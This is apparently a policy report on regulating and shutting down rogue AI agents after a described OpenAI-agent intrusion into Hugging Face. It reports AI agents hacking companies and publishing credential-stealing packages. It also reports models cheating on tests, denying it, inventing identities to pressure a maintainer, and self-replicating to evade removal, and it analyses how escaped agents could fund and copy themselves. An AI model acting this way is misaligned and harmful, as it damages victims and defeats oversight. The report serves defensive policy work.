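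The EU will have to rely heavily on what companies tell it. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders, supported by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and others, that criticizes how the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. The letter asks the EU to build the capacity to check these declarations, for instance by verifying how much computing power a company has used.

### Which incidents companies must report

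Article 55 of the Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. The Act's definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* applies this definition to the Hugging Face break-in. Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and no public information suggests a serious enough breach of fundamental rights. That leaves harm to property, which here seems to mean physical objects. On a literal reading, OpenAI had no duty to report that about 700 of its agents had attacked another company.

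The definition is this narrow because lawmakers wrote it for AI products with a specific purpose and did not adapt it when they added rules on general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. The Commission has tried to fill the gap with guidelines that count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice that OpenAI signed has a similar rule. Neither binds the courts, but only the Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models, so a company that ignores its interpretation takes a considerable risk.

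It is also unclear how far the Act covers models that have never gone on the market. OpenAI did not intend to release the internal model behind most of the attack. LawAI thinks the involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, was the more natural trigger for a report. If every agent had been a copy of the internal model, the duty to report would have been much less certain.

The Act also exempts research, which is why Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asked whether it covers models that escape from a test. According to Stanciuc, legal experts have doubts. The wording of Article 55, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, gives some support to a broad reading. It requires companies to assess and reduce risks that may stem from "the development" of a model, as well as from its sale and use.

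OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in. But LawAI says OpenAI did not report an incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' login details. OpenAI has also not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June.

LawAI wants the rules to cover dangerous near misses, and suggests protecting companies from sanctions over incidents they report, as in aviation. This protection would probably lead to more reports, but it would need limits. Otherwise, a company could run reckless tests and escape punishment by promptly reporting any incidents.

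### California and New York

SB 53, California's law on the most capable models, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from large developers.

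LawAI finds much the same gap in this law as in Europe's. A foreign government could steal the weights of a leading model, and the developer might not have to report it. Theft of a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. The other two categories cover catastrophes with at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and models that deceive their developer to get round controls. Deception counts only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which the developer may find hard to judge.

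When SB 53 requires a developer to report an incident, the report only has to say when it happened, why it counts under the law and whether the company was using the model internally, and include a "short and plain" description. The law gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to demand a technical investigation or a follow-up. LawAI recommends requiring developers to report certain events, such as a cyberattack by a model acting on its own, even if no one is hurt. It also recommends letting officials compel records and testimony, and making companies preserve the evidence for five years.

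California may adopt some of this. In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend amendments, including a new definition of the incidents that developers must report. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) also mentions a law he had just signed, which sets up certification for independent organisations that review AI models. In November the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps on mandatory safety standards. Such standards would be a significant change, because SB 53 requires developers to publish a safety framework but sets no minimum standard for it.

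New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that the act uses the same computing threshold as California's law and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. As in California, loss of control counts as such an incident if it causes death or injury. New York's public records law does not cover the reports, so outsiders may never learn what a company disclosed.

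New York is still building the offices that will enforce the RAISE Act. Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) reported the first appointment in September. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) describes a separate enforcement unit that the attorney general announced on 17 November. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) lists the fines.

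| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement begins | August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Training threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Time to report an incident | "Without undue delay" | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

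New York classes a developer as large if its annual revenue is above $500 million. At that threshold, 3% of revenue would be $15 million, five times New York's maximum fine for a repeat violation. The American fines would be trivial for a company like Alphabet, though a public lawsuit might still be embarrassing.

All three laws identify dangerous models partly by the amount of computing used to train them, a measure that will go out of date as algorithms improve. If the computing needed to train a model of a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 10²⁵ in two years and 10²⁴ in four. The problem may already have arisen, since nobody outside OpenAI can confirm whether the main model in the Hugging Face attack passed California's threshold.

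LawAI's remedy is to attach the reporting duty to the developer, so that a company that has trained one very large model must report incidents involving any of its models. This would work well for OpenAI or Google, but it would not cover a new company that built equally capable models cheaply, without training a very large one. To cover that company, legislators would need a test of what its models can do.

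### A regulator that grants licences

None of these laws requires developers to ask permission before training a model. ControlAI, a campaign group, thinks governments should require it. Its *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes turning national AI safety and security institutes, which study and test advanced AI, into independent regulators. In Britain, the AI Security Institute would take on this role under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

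The regulator would issue three kinds of licence. A developer would need a training licence for any model above 10²⁵ FLOP, and to get one it would have to show how it would reduce the risks and shut the system down if necessary. Cloud companies and data centres that could perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second would need a compute licence, which would require them to track their hardware and check who their customers were. Businesses that built on a licensed model would need an application licence, which would be granted automatically unless they made the model significantly more capable.

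The limit for data centres is low. An H100, one of Nvidia's widely used AI chips, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so about 100 of them would reach it. A data centre that size would need at least three years to train a model that required a training licence. Such a low limit makes it harder for a developer to avoid the rules by splitting its training among small data centres, but it would also cover universities and companies with no plans to build anything dangerous.

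Parliament would have to pass a statute before the British institute could do any of this. The statute would need to define the licences, make it an offence to train a large model without one, and let companies appeal. ControlAI doesn't say how many staff the regulator would need. The 160 people recommended for the EU would be a sensible starting point, but licensing would probably take more, because staff would have to examine every application before the developer could proceed.

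Inspectors would also need the right to enter data centres, compare the hardware with the register and read training records during training. Otherwise a licence would rest on the developer's own description of its work, the weakness the open letter found in the EU's system. Finally, ControlAI would give a safety board the power to order models and applications shut down. This power would be easiest to use during training, before any hospital or business depended on the model.

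ControlAI would also ban some abilities in models of any size: surpassing human intelligence in general tasks, escaping from their designated environments and improving other AI systems. The last ban would disrupt the companies' ordinary work, since AI already writes most of the code at leading developers, according to research published by LawAI. The regulator would have to decide, for example, whether an agent that fixed a bug in a training program had improved an AI system.

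#### Capture by companies and abuse by governments

A regulator needs staff who understand the most advanced models, but most people with that knowledge work for the companies it would regulate or could get a job there. This makes it likely that the regulator will come to serve the industry, a problem called regulatory capture. *AI Governance Under Political Constraints*, an article on LawAI's website, argues that licensing also protects established companies by making it harder for new ones to enter the market.

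The article favors strict liability, which would make developers pay for the harm their systems cause, however careful they were. It argues that courts are harder to capture than agencies, and that legislators wouldn't have to agree beforehand on how dangerous AI is. A New Jersey bill would similarly let the attorney general seek penalties and damages whenever a developer's AI system engages in criminal conduct.

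Liability would suit the Hugging Face case, where the victim can add up its costs. It would work badly for a catastrophe, because no company could pay for a million deaths, and a company that would go bankrupt anyway has little financial reason to keep the harm from getting worse. So licensing seems worth the risk of regulatory capture for the few systems that could do damage on that scale, and liability seems better for most other systems.

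Governments can also misuse their power over AI companies. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or in fully autonomous weapons. In March the department declared the company a "supply chain risk" and excluded it from the department's systems. A federal judge in California concluded that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, but an appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under a related law. Anthropic has asked that court to rehear the case.

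Another article that LawAI published argues that Congress wrote the law with sabotage and espionage in mind, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly. Whichever court is right, a government that could revoke a training licence would have a much stronger threat in such a dispute. Published reasons for each decision, fast appeals and a board that ministers can't dismiss at will would make this kind of abuse harder.

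### International inspection

A national regulator can't license a developer in another country, and a company that dislikes the rules might move. Uuk reports that the EU has renewed its push for a global agreement and Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation in California, published a more detailed and more drastic plan than either of these.

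MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a draft treaty. Superintelligence means AI that far outperforms people at intellectual work, and MIRI thinks building it with today's methods could lead to human extinction. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitored those between 10²² and 10²⁴. People could keep using existing AI that the coalition considered safe, but companies could not train more powerful successors.

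The two countries don't trust each other, so inspectors would have to check that both were complying. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker uses nuclear inspection as a model. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency compare the nuclear material that a state has declared with what they find, and leave seals and cameras to monitor it between visits. They aim to notice if about 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for a bomb, goes missing.

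AI chips are the closest equivalent to plutonium, because training a leading model takes thousands of highly specialised chips and very few factories can make them. Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed. That preparation includes finding a way to check what a chip has done without exposing its owner's commercial or military secrets.

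#### Measuring computing and tracking chips

Inspectors could estimate the computing behind a model with a simple formula:

training computing = number of chips × operations per second for each chip × training time in seconds

MIRI's draft would require anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s to keep them in a facility that inspectors could monitor. In practice, chips run well below their top speed. At 40% of it, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations, but 10,000 would take about three days. Someone who hid a few chips would therefore gain little. In a large data centre, though, inspectors would have to check what the chips had been used for as well as count them.

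Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to do this in 2023. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a copy of part of the model it was working on. The developer would keep records that explained how it had trained that model, and inspectors would pick chips at random and check that the copies matched the records. Suppose a developer secretly used 1,000 of its 100,000 chips for banned training. A random sample of 300 chips would have a 95% chance of including at least one of the thousand, since

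1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

This works only if the developer can't tamper with the saved copies and has no chips that the inspectors don't know about. Chip tracking would therefore have to begin at the factory. Each new chip could have an entry in an international register, and its owners would report when they sold or scrapped it.

The chip could also help prove its location by answering a coded message from a server in a known place. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A smuggler could delay the reply but not speed it up. Chips sold before the register existed would be harder to find, and governments would have to trace them through sales records and searches.

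Better algorithms would weaken a treaty, just as they weaken the American and European thresholds, because a banned model might eventually need so few chips that someone could hide them. MIRI's draft therefore also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement impossible to verify. This ban is probably the hardest part to enforce, since a few people can work on an algorithm with very little equipment. Inspectors would have to interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers and spies, which could mean watching scientists who had done nothing wrong. The treaty would also put most of the world's AI computing under the supervision of a coalition led by two governments, so it would need strong protections to stop either one from using inspections to steal secrets or hold back rivals.

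#### When a state refuses

Under MIRI's draft, members could demand an inspection of a suspicious site and would try to keep AI chips away from countries that refused to join. They could use sanctions to stop a dangerous project, and force as a last resort. Nuclear inspection has a mixed record with states that refuse to cooperate. Despite a warning from inspectors, nobody acted in time to stop North Korea, which expelled the inspectors in 2002, withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

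The International Atomic Energy Agency can refer a state to the United Nations Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. Under a similar arrangement for AI, the two countries that matter most could each block their own punishment. The agreement would therefore work only if each believed that it was better off inside it than in a race with the other.

*How to Make an AI Deal With China*, also on LawAI's website, argues that China would not believe this while American export controls kept it short of chips. A country with fewer chips can still hope to catch up by finding better algorithms, perhaps with AI's help, but not if it agrees to limit that research. The article recommends offering China equal access to chips in return for limits on both sides, much as Cold War nuclear treaties left the United States and the Soviet Union with roughly equal arsenals. It acknowledges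 that Chinese systems could then catch up with American ones and might overtake them. An American government that feared a Chinese lead more than losing control of AI would be unlikely to accept those terms.

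## An agency to find and shut down AI that no one controls

Licences and treaties give an authority power over whoever owns the model or the chips. If an AI system has already escaped its owner's control, somebody has to find it and shut it down. As of December 2026, neither the United States nor Britain appears to have given any agency that job.

Several existing agencies could do part of this work. The FBI can get warrants and seize servers, but only when it suspects a crime. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps the victims of attacks, mostly with advice. American military hackers can break into computers abroad, but this is diplomatically difficult if the computers belong to a company in an allied country. Britain's AI Security Institute probably understands the models better than any police force does, but it can't order a cloud company to do anything.

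CNN found little agreement in the White House about who is responsible for overseeing AI, and quoted an expert close to the discussions who called the situation "somewhat of a mess right now". Responsibility for testing models is also split. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says an executive order directs CISA, the Treasury and the National Security Agency (NSA) to set up a classified testing process together.

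The American government has one power that works quickly, which is to block access to AI models through export controls. The Commerce Department did this temporarily to new Anthropic models in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). But this works only on a company that controls access to its model, so it would not stop a copy on somebody else's server.

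### How officials responded to the July attack

Hugging Face went to the police before anyone knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions both the police report and the hiring of outside forensic specialists. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reports that the FBI declined to comment. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had meant no harm. The Record could not establish whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint (*OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). There is no public sign that any police force helped stop or trace the attack.

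Legislators mostly asked for information. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, reports that a House subcommittee on cybersecurity requested a briefing from OpenAI and that a group of state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*, on Rep. Ted Lieu's website, reports that Senator Mark Warner had just proposed that companies submit their most powerful models to the NSA for testing before release, and that he said the attack showed why such testing was needed. His proposal might not have helped, since the main model was still inside OpenAI and had no release date.

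Al Jazeera's *How are companies, governments responding to the OpenAI hack?* reports that in the week of OpenAI's announcement, Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed that a model it was examining had tried to hack its testing systems. Every leading model the institute tested had tried to cheat, and the models rarely admitted this when asked.

On 4 August the institute published a fuller account of 17 unsanctioned actions during its own tests. Claude Mythos 5 took 15 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, IST explains, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer saw through the scheme and refused the code. The institute had switched off the models' usual safeguards and given them internet access, so the tests are weak evidence of how often the models would act this way in ordinary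 use. But the attempt took place in a government body's own test, and stopping it depended on an outsider noticing.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Of the proposals, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) comes closest to naming an agency. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. The German broadcaster DW quotes Lieu as saying that the federal government needs "the clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models".

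The bill would give this authority to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA. Large AI companies would have to keep the technical means to stop a model running, cut off its users or shut it down entirely. If the Secretary decided that a serious incident had occurred, the government could order a company to do any of these things. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, and inspectors would check that it had obeyed. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. Disobeying could cost $20 million a day.

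These powers would be useful in an emergency, but it is unclear whether they would have covered the attack on Hugging Face. The bill excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing". Its definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, which the agents had clearly left. But the bill does not define "structured testing", so OpenAI could have argued that the whole episode was a test. The bill also applies only to companies that offer the technology to outsiders and earn at least $500 million a year from it. GPT-5.6 Sol might meet those conditions, but the internal model that did most of the damage had no outside users.

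Rep. Ted Lieu wanted Congress to pass the bill by the end of 2026 because "advanced closed-weight models" were already hacking companies, his office wrote in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). The bill would let the Secretary revise its definitions every year, taking into account how developers release their weights. But an order under the bill would achieve little against an agent that ran an open-weight model on rented servers and had no owner to carry out the order.

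### What the agency would be looking for

*Self-Sovereign Agent*, which Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, wrote with three colleagues, defines such a system by four properties:

- **Operational independence.** It works without anyone supervising it in real time.
- **Resource autonomy.** It gets and spends enough money or computing credit to keep itself going.
- **Persistence.** It can move or copy itself between hosts, so no one party can easily shut it down.
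- **Adaptive capability.** It changes its methods when, say, a website bans it or its customers lose interest.

An agent can have only some of these, and what it lacks determines how to stop it. If it runs on its owner's account, the owner can close the account. If it pays its own bills but runs on a single rented server, the hosting company can turn the server off. An agent that can start copies elsewhere would survive that shutdown, and one that also adapts might survive a long campaign against it.

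Song and colleagues acknowledged in April 2026 that no agent yet fully had all four properties. Part of the reason was economic. To sustain itself, an agent must earn at least as much as it spends on running its model, other software, server rental, transaction fees and retries. They mention a model that costs about a dollar an hour to run in some configurations, and an agent that made about $200 in a week by publishing over 2,000 blog posts. An agent with that income and that model would spend about $168 a week running the model, leaving about $32 for everything else.

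Their other reason for doubt is outdated. In the autumn of 2025 the best agent could complete only 2.5% of a set of real freelance projects to a professional standard, but in November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic could close the account of an agent that relied on Fable, so the abilities of open-weight models matter more here. The best open-weight models are some months behind.

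In November 2024, METR, which later investigated the Hugging Face attack, described a whole population of such agents. The rogue replication threat model, by Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes, was a forecast about future AI systems that copy themselves across the internet, get hold of money and computers, and hide from the authorities. Two later studies of models from mid-2025 or earlier disagreed about whether the models could copy themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute now includes simplified self-replication among the abilities it tracks in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Nobody has reported that the agents of July 2026 copied themselves to outside computers.

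A critic quoted in the forum post *How do you shut down an escaped model?* doubts that escaped agents would achieve much, because they would live "at the fringes of human society" and spend their time fighting off people's attempts to remove them. It seems an agency would want to keep them in that position, but the critic assumes that someone is trying to remove them.

### Why computing leaves a trail

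An AI agent needs computing power for as long as it runs, and usually somebody charges for that power. Investigators can start by tracing the payments back to their source and forward to the company that owns the hardware.

Banks require customers to be people or registered firms, so Song and colleagues expect these agents to use cryptocurrency. No authority can switch off a cryptocurrency wallet, because whoever holds its secret key controls the money. But most cryptocurrencies record every payment on a public ledger, which anyone can read without a warrant. The exchange that turns the coins into dollars and the company that rents out the server are businesses that keep records, and a court can order them to refuse the money.

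Investigators may also be able to trace the payments to a person. Song and colleagues describe three ways for an agent's copies to handle their earnings. Each copy could keep its own, all of them could share a wallet with the developer, or each could pay the developer a share of its surplus. They think the last two, which enrich the developer, are likely to appear first. That would help investigators, who could follow the payments of surplus to whoever collects them.

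Lack of money can also hold an agent back, but the agent may find a free alternative. In one of the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, Claude Mythos 5 tried to publish a malicious software package. It needed an email address to register, and to get one it needed a phone number. IST recounts that it tried and failed to get money for a number, then found a free email provider and registered. The package ran on fifteen real systems before it was taken down about an hour later.

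Some agents would leave much less of a financial trail. The experimental worm built at CleverHans ran on the machines it infected, so it had nothing to pay for, but whoever pays for those machines would receive a larger electricity or cloud bill and may eventually ask why. Some cryptocurrencies also hide who paid whom. An agent that sold honest work and paid its bills promptly would look like any other small online business, so investigators might have no reason to examine its accounts.

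### One agent in three countries

Suppose someone has released an AI agent to sell poster designs. It runs an open-weight model on servers it rents from companies in Virginia, Germany and Russia, and it has started sending false invoices to small firms. An American agency takes the case. The table shows what each step would probably require under existing law, with rough estimates of the time.

| Step | Legal power | Skill | Time |
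|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the agent | None, if a bank or hosting company reports what it sees | Recognising automated activity | Days to weeks |
| Confirm that no person is directing it | Subpoenas and court orders for account and payment records | Reading an agent's logs, tracing payments | Days, and perhaps never with certainty |
| Locate the hardware | Court orders to hosting companies | Network analysis | Hours to days with a cooperative company |
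| Compel the providers | A warrant in Virginia, a request to German authorities, nothing dependable in Russia | Prosecutors who know foreign procedure | Hours to months |
| Preserve the evidence | A preservation request, which American providers must obey for 90 days | Copying a running machine's memory | Hours |
| Find other copies | Further warrants, country by country | Malware analysis, scanning networks | Weeks, with no clear end |

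An agent on rented servers would be hard to notice, because each hosting company would see only part of its activity and each victim only one odd invoice. OpenAI had far better information about its own agents in July and still took more than a week to notice what they were doing. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, propose an exchange through which AI and cloud companies would share what they know about hostile agents, which would help a great deal in this case. Companies are also trying to respond faster. Under OpenAI's new procedure, an AI monitor alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false (Axios, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, 2026). But an agent on rented servers would have no such monitor.

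To check whether a person is directing the AI agent, investigators would look for human logins, payments to a person, or instructions from outside. Finding none would not prove that the agent was acting alone, since a careful criminal would leave no such traces. A sensible agency would set a deadline, perhaps two days, and then treat the agent as uncontrolled while detectives kept looking for an owner.

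**Locating the hardware.** The payments and network addresses should identify the three hosting companies. Usually, only a company's own records will show which of its machines the agent is using, because cloud providers move customers' programs between machines.

A forum post about escaped models raises the question of whether Amazon's cloud staff would have the legal right to shut one down, given that no law forbids a rogue AI from renting a server. In this case they would, because fraud breaches practically any hosting contract and gives a judge grounds for a warrant. If the agent had only sold posters, the agency might have had no legal basis for acting. Closing that gap would require legislation, such as a law allowing courts to suspend a system that has no responsible owner.

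Song and colleagues discuss a more ambitious remedy, giving such agents a limited legal identity so that a court could fine them or require them to carry insurance. But they worry that people would use the agent to avoid liability themselves, and they prefer to combine powers to freeze an agent's funds with continuing liability for whoever helped deploy it.

Germany belongs to the Convention on Cybercrime, a treaty under which national contact points answer urgent requests at any hour. German authorities could have the server's data preserved quickly, but a formal request for the data can take months. Russia has not joined the convention. If the Russian company ignored the agency, the remaining options would be to block payments to it, impose sanctions, or ask other networks to stop carrying its traffic.

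Investigators have to start preserving evidence before the shutdown, because the agent's current plans and the keys to its wallet may exist only in a machine's working memory, which is lost when the power goes off. They would also need AI models that won't refuse to help with the investigation. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack with leading American models, the models refused because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead. An agency should arrange access to suitable models in advance.

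**Finding other copies.** If the agency shut down Virginia on Monday and Germany on Thursday, the surviving copies could spend the days between renting replacements. *Self-Sovereign Agent* treats this as a race between the rate at which new copies start and the rate at which defenders remove them. With three copies at the beginning, the average number after t days is roughly

N = 3 × e^((s − r)t)

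where s is the number of new copies that each copy starts per day, and r is the share of copies that defenders remove per day. Suppose each copy starts another every four days, so s is 0.25. If defenders need ten days on average to remove a copy, r is 0.1 and there are about 270 copies after a month. If they need two days, r is 0.5 and the agent has almost certainly gone.

The formula holds only if the agent can always afford another server. At a dollar an hour, 270 copies would cost about $6,500 a day, and stealing that much from small firms would attract attention. Still, speed seems to matter more than force in this example. An agency might be more likely to stop the agent in time if it had already agreed procedures with the main hosting companies, instead of having to find out how to contact them.

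### Electromagnetic pulses and an internet shutdown

If the agency failed badly enough, a government might consider measures that affect the whole world. Vermeer (2025) examines three of them for the research institute RAND in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. He assumes an AI system has spread worldwide and threatens both humanity and the American government, and he considers what the United States could do alone and at short notice.

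The most violent option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, sending out electromagnetic pulses that make voltages surge in wires and can destroy electronics. At its strongest, a pulse reaches 50,000 volts per metre, enough to induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna. But a building with metal walls and no windows would cut the pulse to about a tenth of that strength, and data centres may happen to be well shielded. Each explosion's strongest effects would cover only about 100,000 square kilometres, so reaching a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150 weapons. The pulses might wreck the power grids that people needed to fight back while leaving the AI running in shielded buildings. Other nuclear powers could also easily mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

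Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but probably wouldn't work either, because engineers designed it to survive the loss of its parts. Vermeer considers three methods:

- **Withdrawing the routes.** The large networks that carry most traffic tell one another which addresses they can reach. If all of them withdrew these announcements at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But many of the companies are outside the United States, and a capable AI might set up routes of its own through smaller networks.
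- **Disabling the directory.** Twelve organisations run the root servers that help computers turn names into numerical addresses, and nine of the twelve have their headquarters in the United States. This makes the directory the easiest target. Yet other computers keep copies of its entries, so most lookups would go on working for about a day, and an AI could simply use the numbers.
- **Cutting the physical links.** There are over 1,000 exchange points where networks meet, and over 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would disrupt most traffic. Satellites and private cables would carry some of the rest.

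Even a successful internet shutdown would only stop the AI from spreading and coordinating. People would still have to remove it from each machine and organise that work without the internet.

The last option is to use other AI against the rogue system. Vermeer discusses "digital vermin", which would multiply and use up the computing power that the rogue system needed, and "hunter/killer" AI, which would find the rogue system and delete it. He thinks these are more likely to work than the other options, partly because a hunter could use whole data centres while the rogue system had to scavenge for computing power. But neither exists yet, and a hunter under close human control might lose, while giving it enough freedom to win could make it dangerous too.

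Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, and says these would probably be better wherever someone could identify the targets. Since most of the drastic options are for a government that no longer knows where the AI is, this is quite a strong argument for the less dramatic kind of agency in the three-country example.

### A Super-Intelligence Response Team

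In *The AI Kill Switch is Dead*, Rick Smith proposes an American team to deal with rogue AI. Smith founded Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras. He wrote in early 2026, just after a free program called OpenClaw had let very large numbers of people run agents on their own computers. Those agents still mostly relied on commercial models, which companies could cut off. Smith expected people to switch to open-weight models within a year or two, leaving "no CEO to call" to have an agent cut off.

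His Super-Intelligence Response Team would belong to either DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency) or a new agency. Government specialists would work in a joint command with engineers from the leading AI companies, whose chief executives would be available at once in an emergency. The team would hold regular "breakout drills" with the companies and use its own "Hunter AIs" to patrol the internet and neutralise rogue agents. It would also have a direct line to a Chinese counterpart, modelled on the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow.

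The drills are the easiest part to defend. IST ran two exercises in 2025 on a loss of control at an AI company, and concluded that monitoring and response lagged well behind what the models could do. RAND has run a similar scenario four times. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes participants playing senior members of the National Security Council who had to advise the president on a worldwide cyberattack by rogue agents. Exercises like these are cheap, and a government could learn from them that nobody in the room has the authority to give an order. The hotline would also be useful, since an American agency can't get a warrant for a server in Shenzhen.

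The hunters are harder to justify. One of Smith's readers worried that a system trained to destroy rogue AI might respond to a false alarm by shutting down critical infrastructure. The hunters also raise a legal problem, because entering private computers without permission would be much the same thing as what the agents that broke into Hugging Face did, and a foreign government might treat the intrusion as an attack. The agency should probably start with hunters that can only search and report, and leave the decision to delete anything to a person with a warrant.

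The joint command has a conflict of interest, because the companies would be helping to decide whether to shut down their own products or a competitor's. They know their models best and should advise, but the order should come from an official who can be dismissed and whom a court can overrule.

Another reader thought any human team would fall behind agents that multiply exponentially. This reader preferred to slow the agents down in advance, for instance by checking who is buying large amounts of computing power. In the earlier formula, this lowers s instead of raising r. The checks would also help the team, since halving the rate of copying would give it more time to remove each copy.

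### Too weak to matter or too strong to stop

A sceptic could say that such an agency would always be either unnecessary or ineffective. Ordinary security staff and police can deal with an AI system that is weaker than a good team of human hackers, while one that is far more capable than people will outwit the agency too.

The July attack partly supports the claim about weaker systems, because Hugging Face removed the agents without government help. But Hugging Face is an AI company that uses AI to defend itself, and IST points out that similar intrusions could easily have done more damage at less well-defended organisations. A small hospital, for example, would have needed outside help. OpenAI could also turn its agents off, whereas a self-sustaining agent removed from one victim's network would just move to another.

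The claim about very capable systems is stronger. Vermeer's analysis suggests that once such a system had spread worldwide, nothing a government could do at short notice would reliably remove it. An earlier RAND paper gave a more optimistic view of protecting American infrastructure from superintelligence. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that if this could be done, it would also protect people from a company or rogue state that controlled a superintelligence. But it is hard to see why defences designed by human security experts would stop a system that outperformed all of them.

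This leaves the systems in between, and the sceptic must assume that AI will pass through that range too quickly for an agency to be useful. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* gives a reason why it might not. An escaped system of roughly human ability might want to build a more capable successor, but like human developers, it could not be sure that the successor would share its goals. It might decide that the risk was too great and try to survive as it was. The argument is speculative, and would fail if the system solved that problem or if people built the successor themselves. Developers will presumably keep improving their models, so AI could pass through the range quickly even if no escaped system ever improved itself.

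The sceptic also overlooks how uneven current models' abilities are. Claude Mythos 5 got malicious code onto fifteen real systems but could not pay for a phone number. A system like that could defeat an ordinary company's security staff and still depend on accounts, payments and rented machines that an agency knew how to cut off. Even a much more capable system would probably start on a few computers, and shutting those down within the first few hours or days might be enough to stop it.

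## Using AI and agent identification to police other AI

In five days of July 2026, OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on their improvised message board. At one minute each, a person would need nearly 1,200 hours to read them, or about 29 weeks of full-time work. Extra readers would help, and METR's three investigators learned a great deal in six days, but they arrived after the attack was over. Anyone who wants to stop such an attack while it is happening has to keep up with the agents.

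In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) complain that courts decide who is responsible for an agent's actions slowly and after the fact, if at all. Investigators dealing with large numbers of agents therefore need to spot harmful behaviour in time and trace it to someone who can be held responsible. AI that monitors other AI might help with the first task, and agent identifiers with the second.

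### AI systems that watch other agents

In *A Criminology of Machines* (2025), the criminologist Gian Maria Campedelli suggests building "policing agents" that would monitor other AI systems in real time and intervene when their behaviour crossed a preset threshold. He calls the idea provocative but points out that security software has long detected and blocked malicious programs faster than people could. Developers might build auditing into the AI systems, or regulators might test agents in a controlled environment before release. Those tests could also train the policing agents to recognise new threats.

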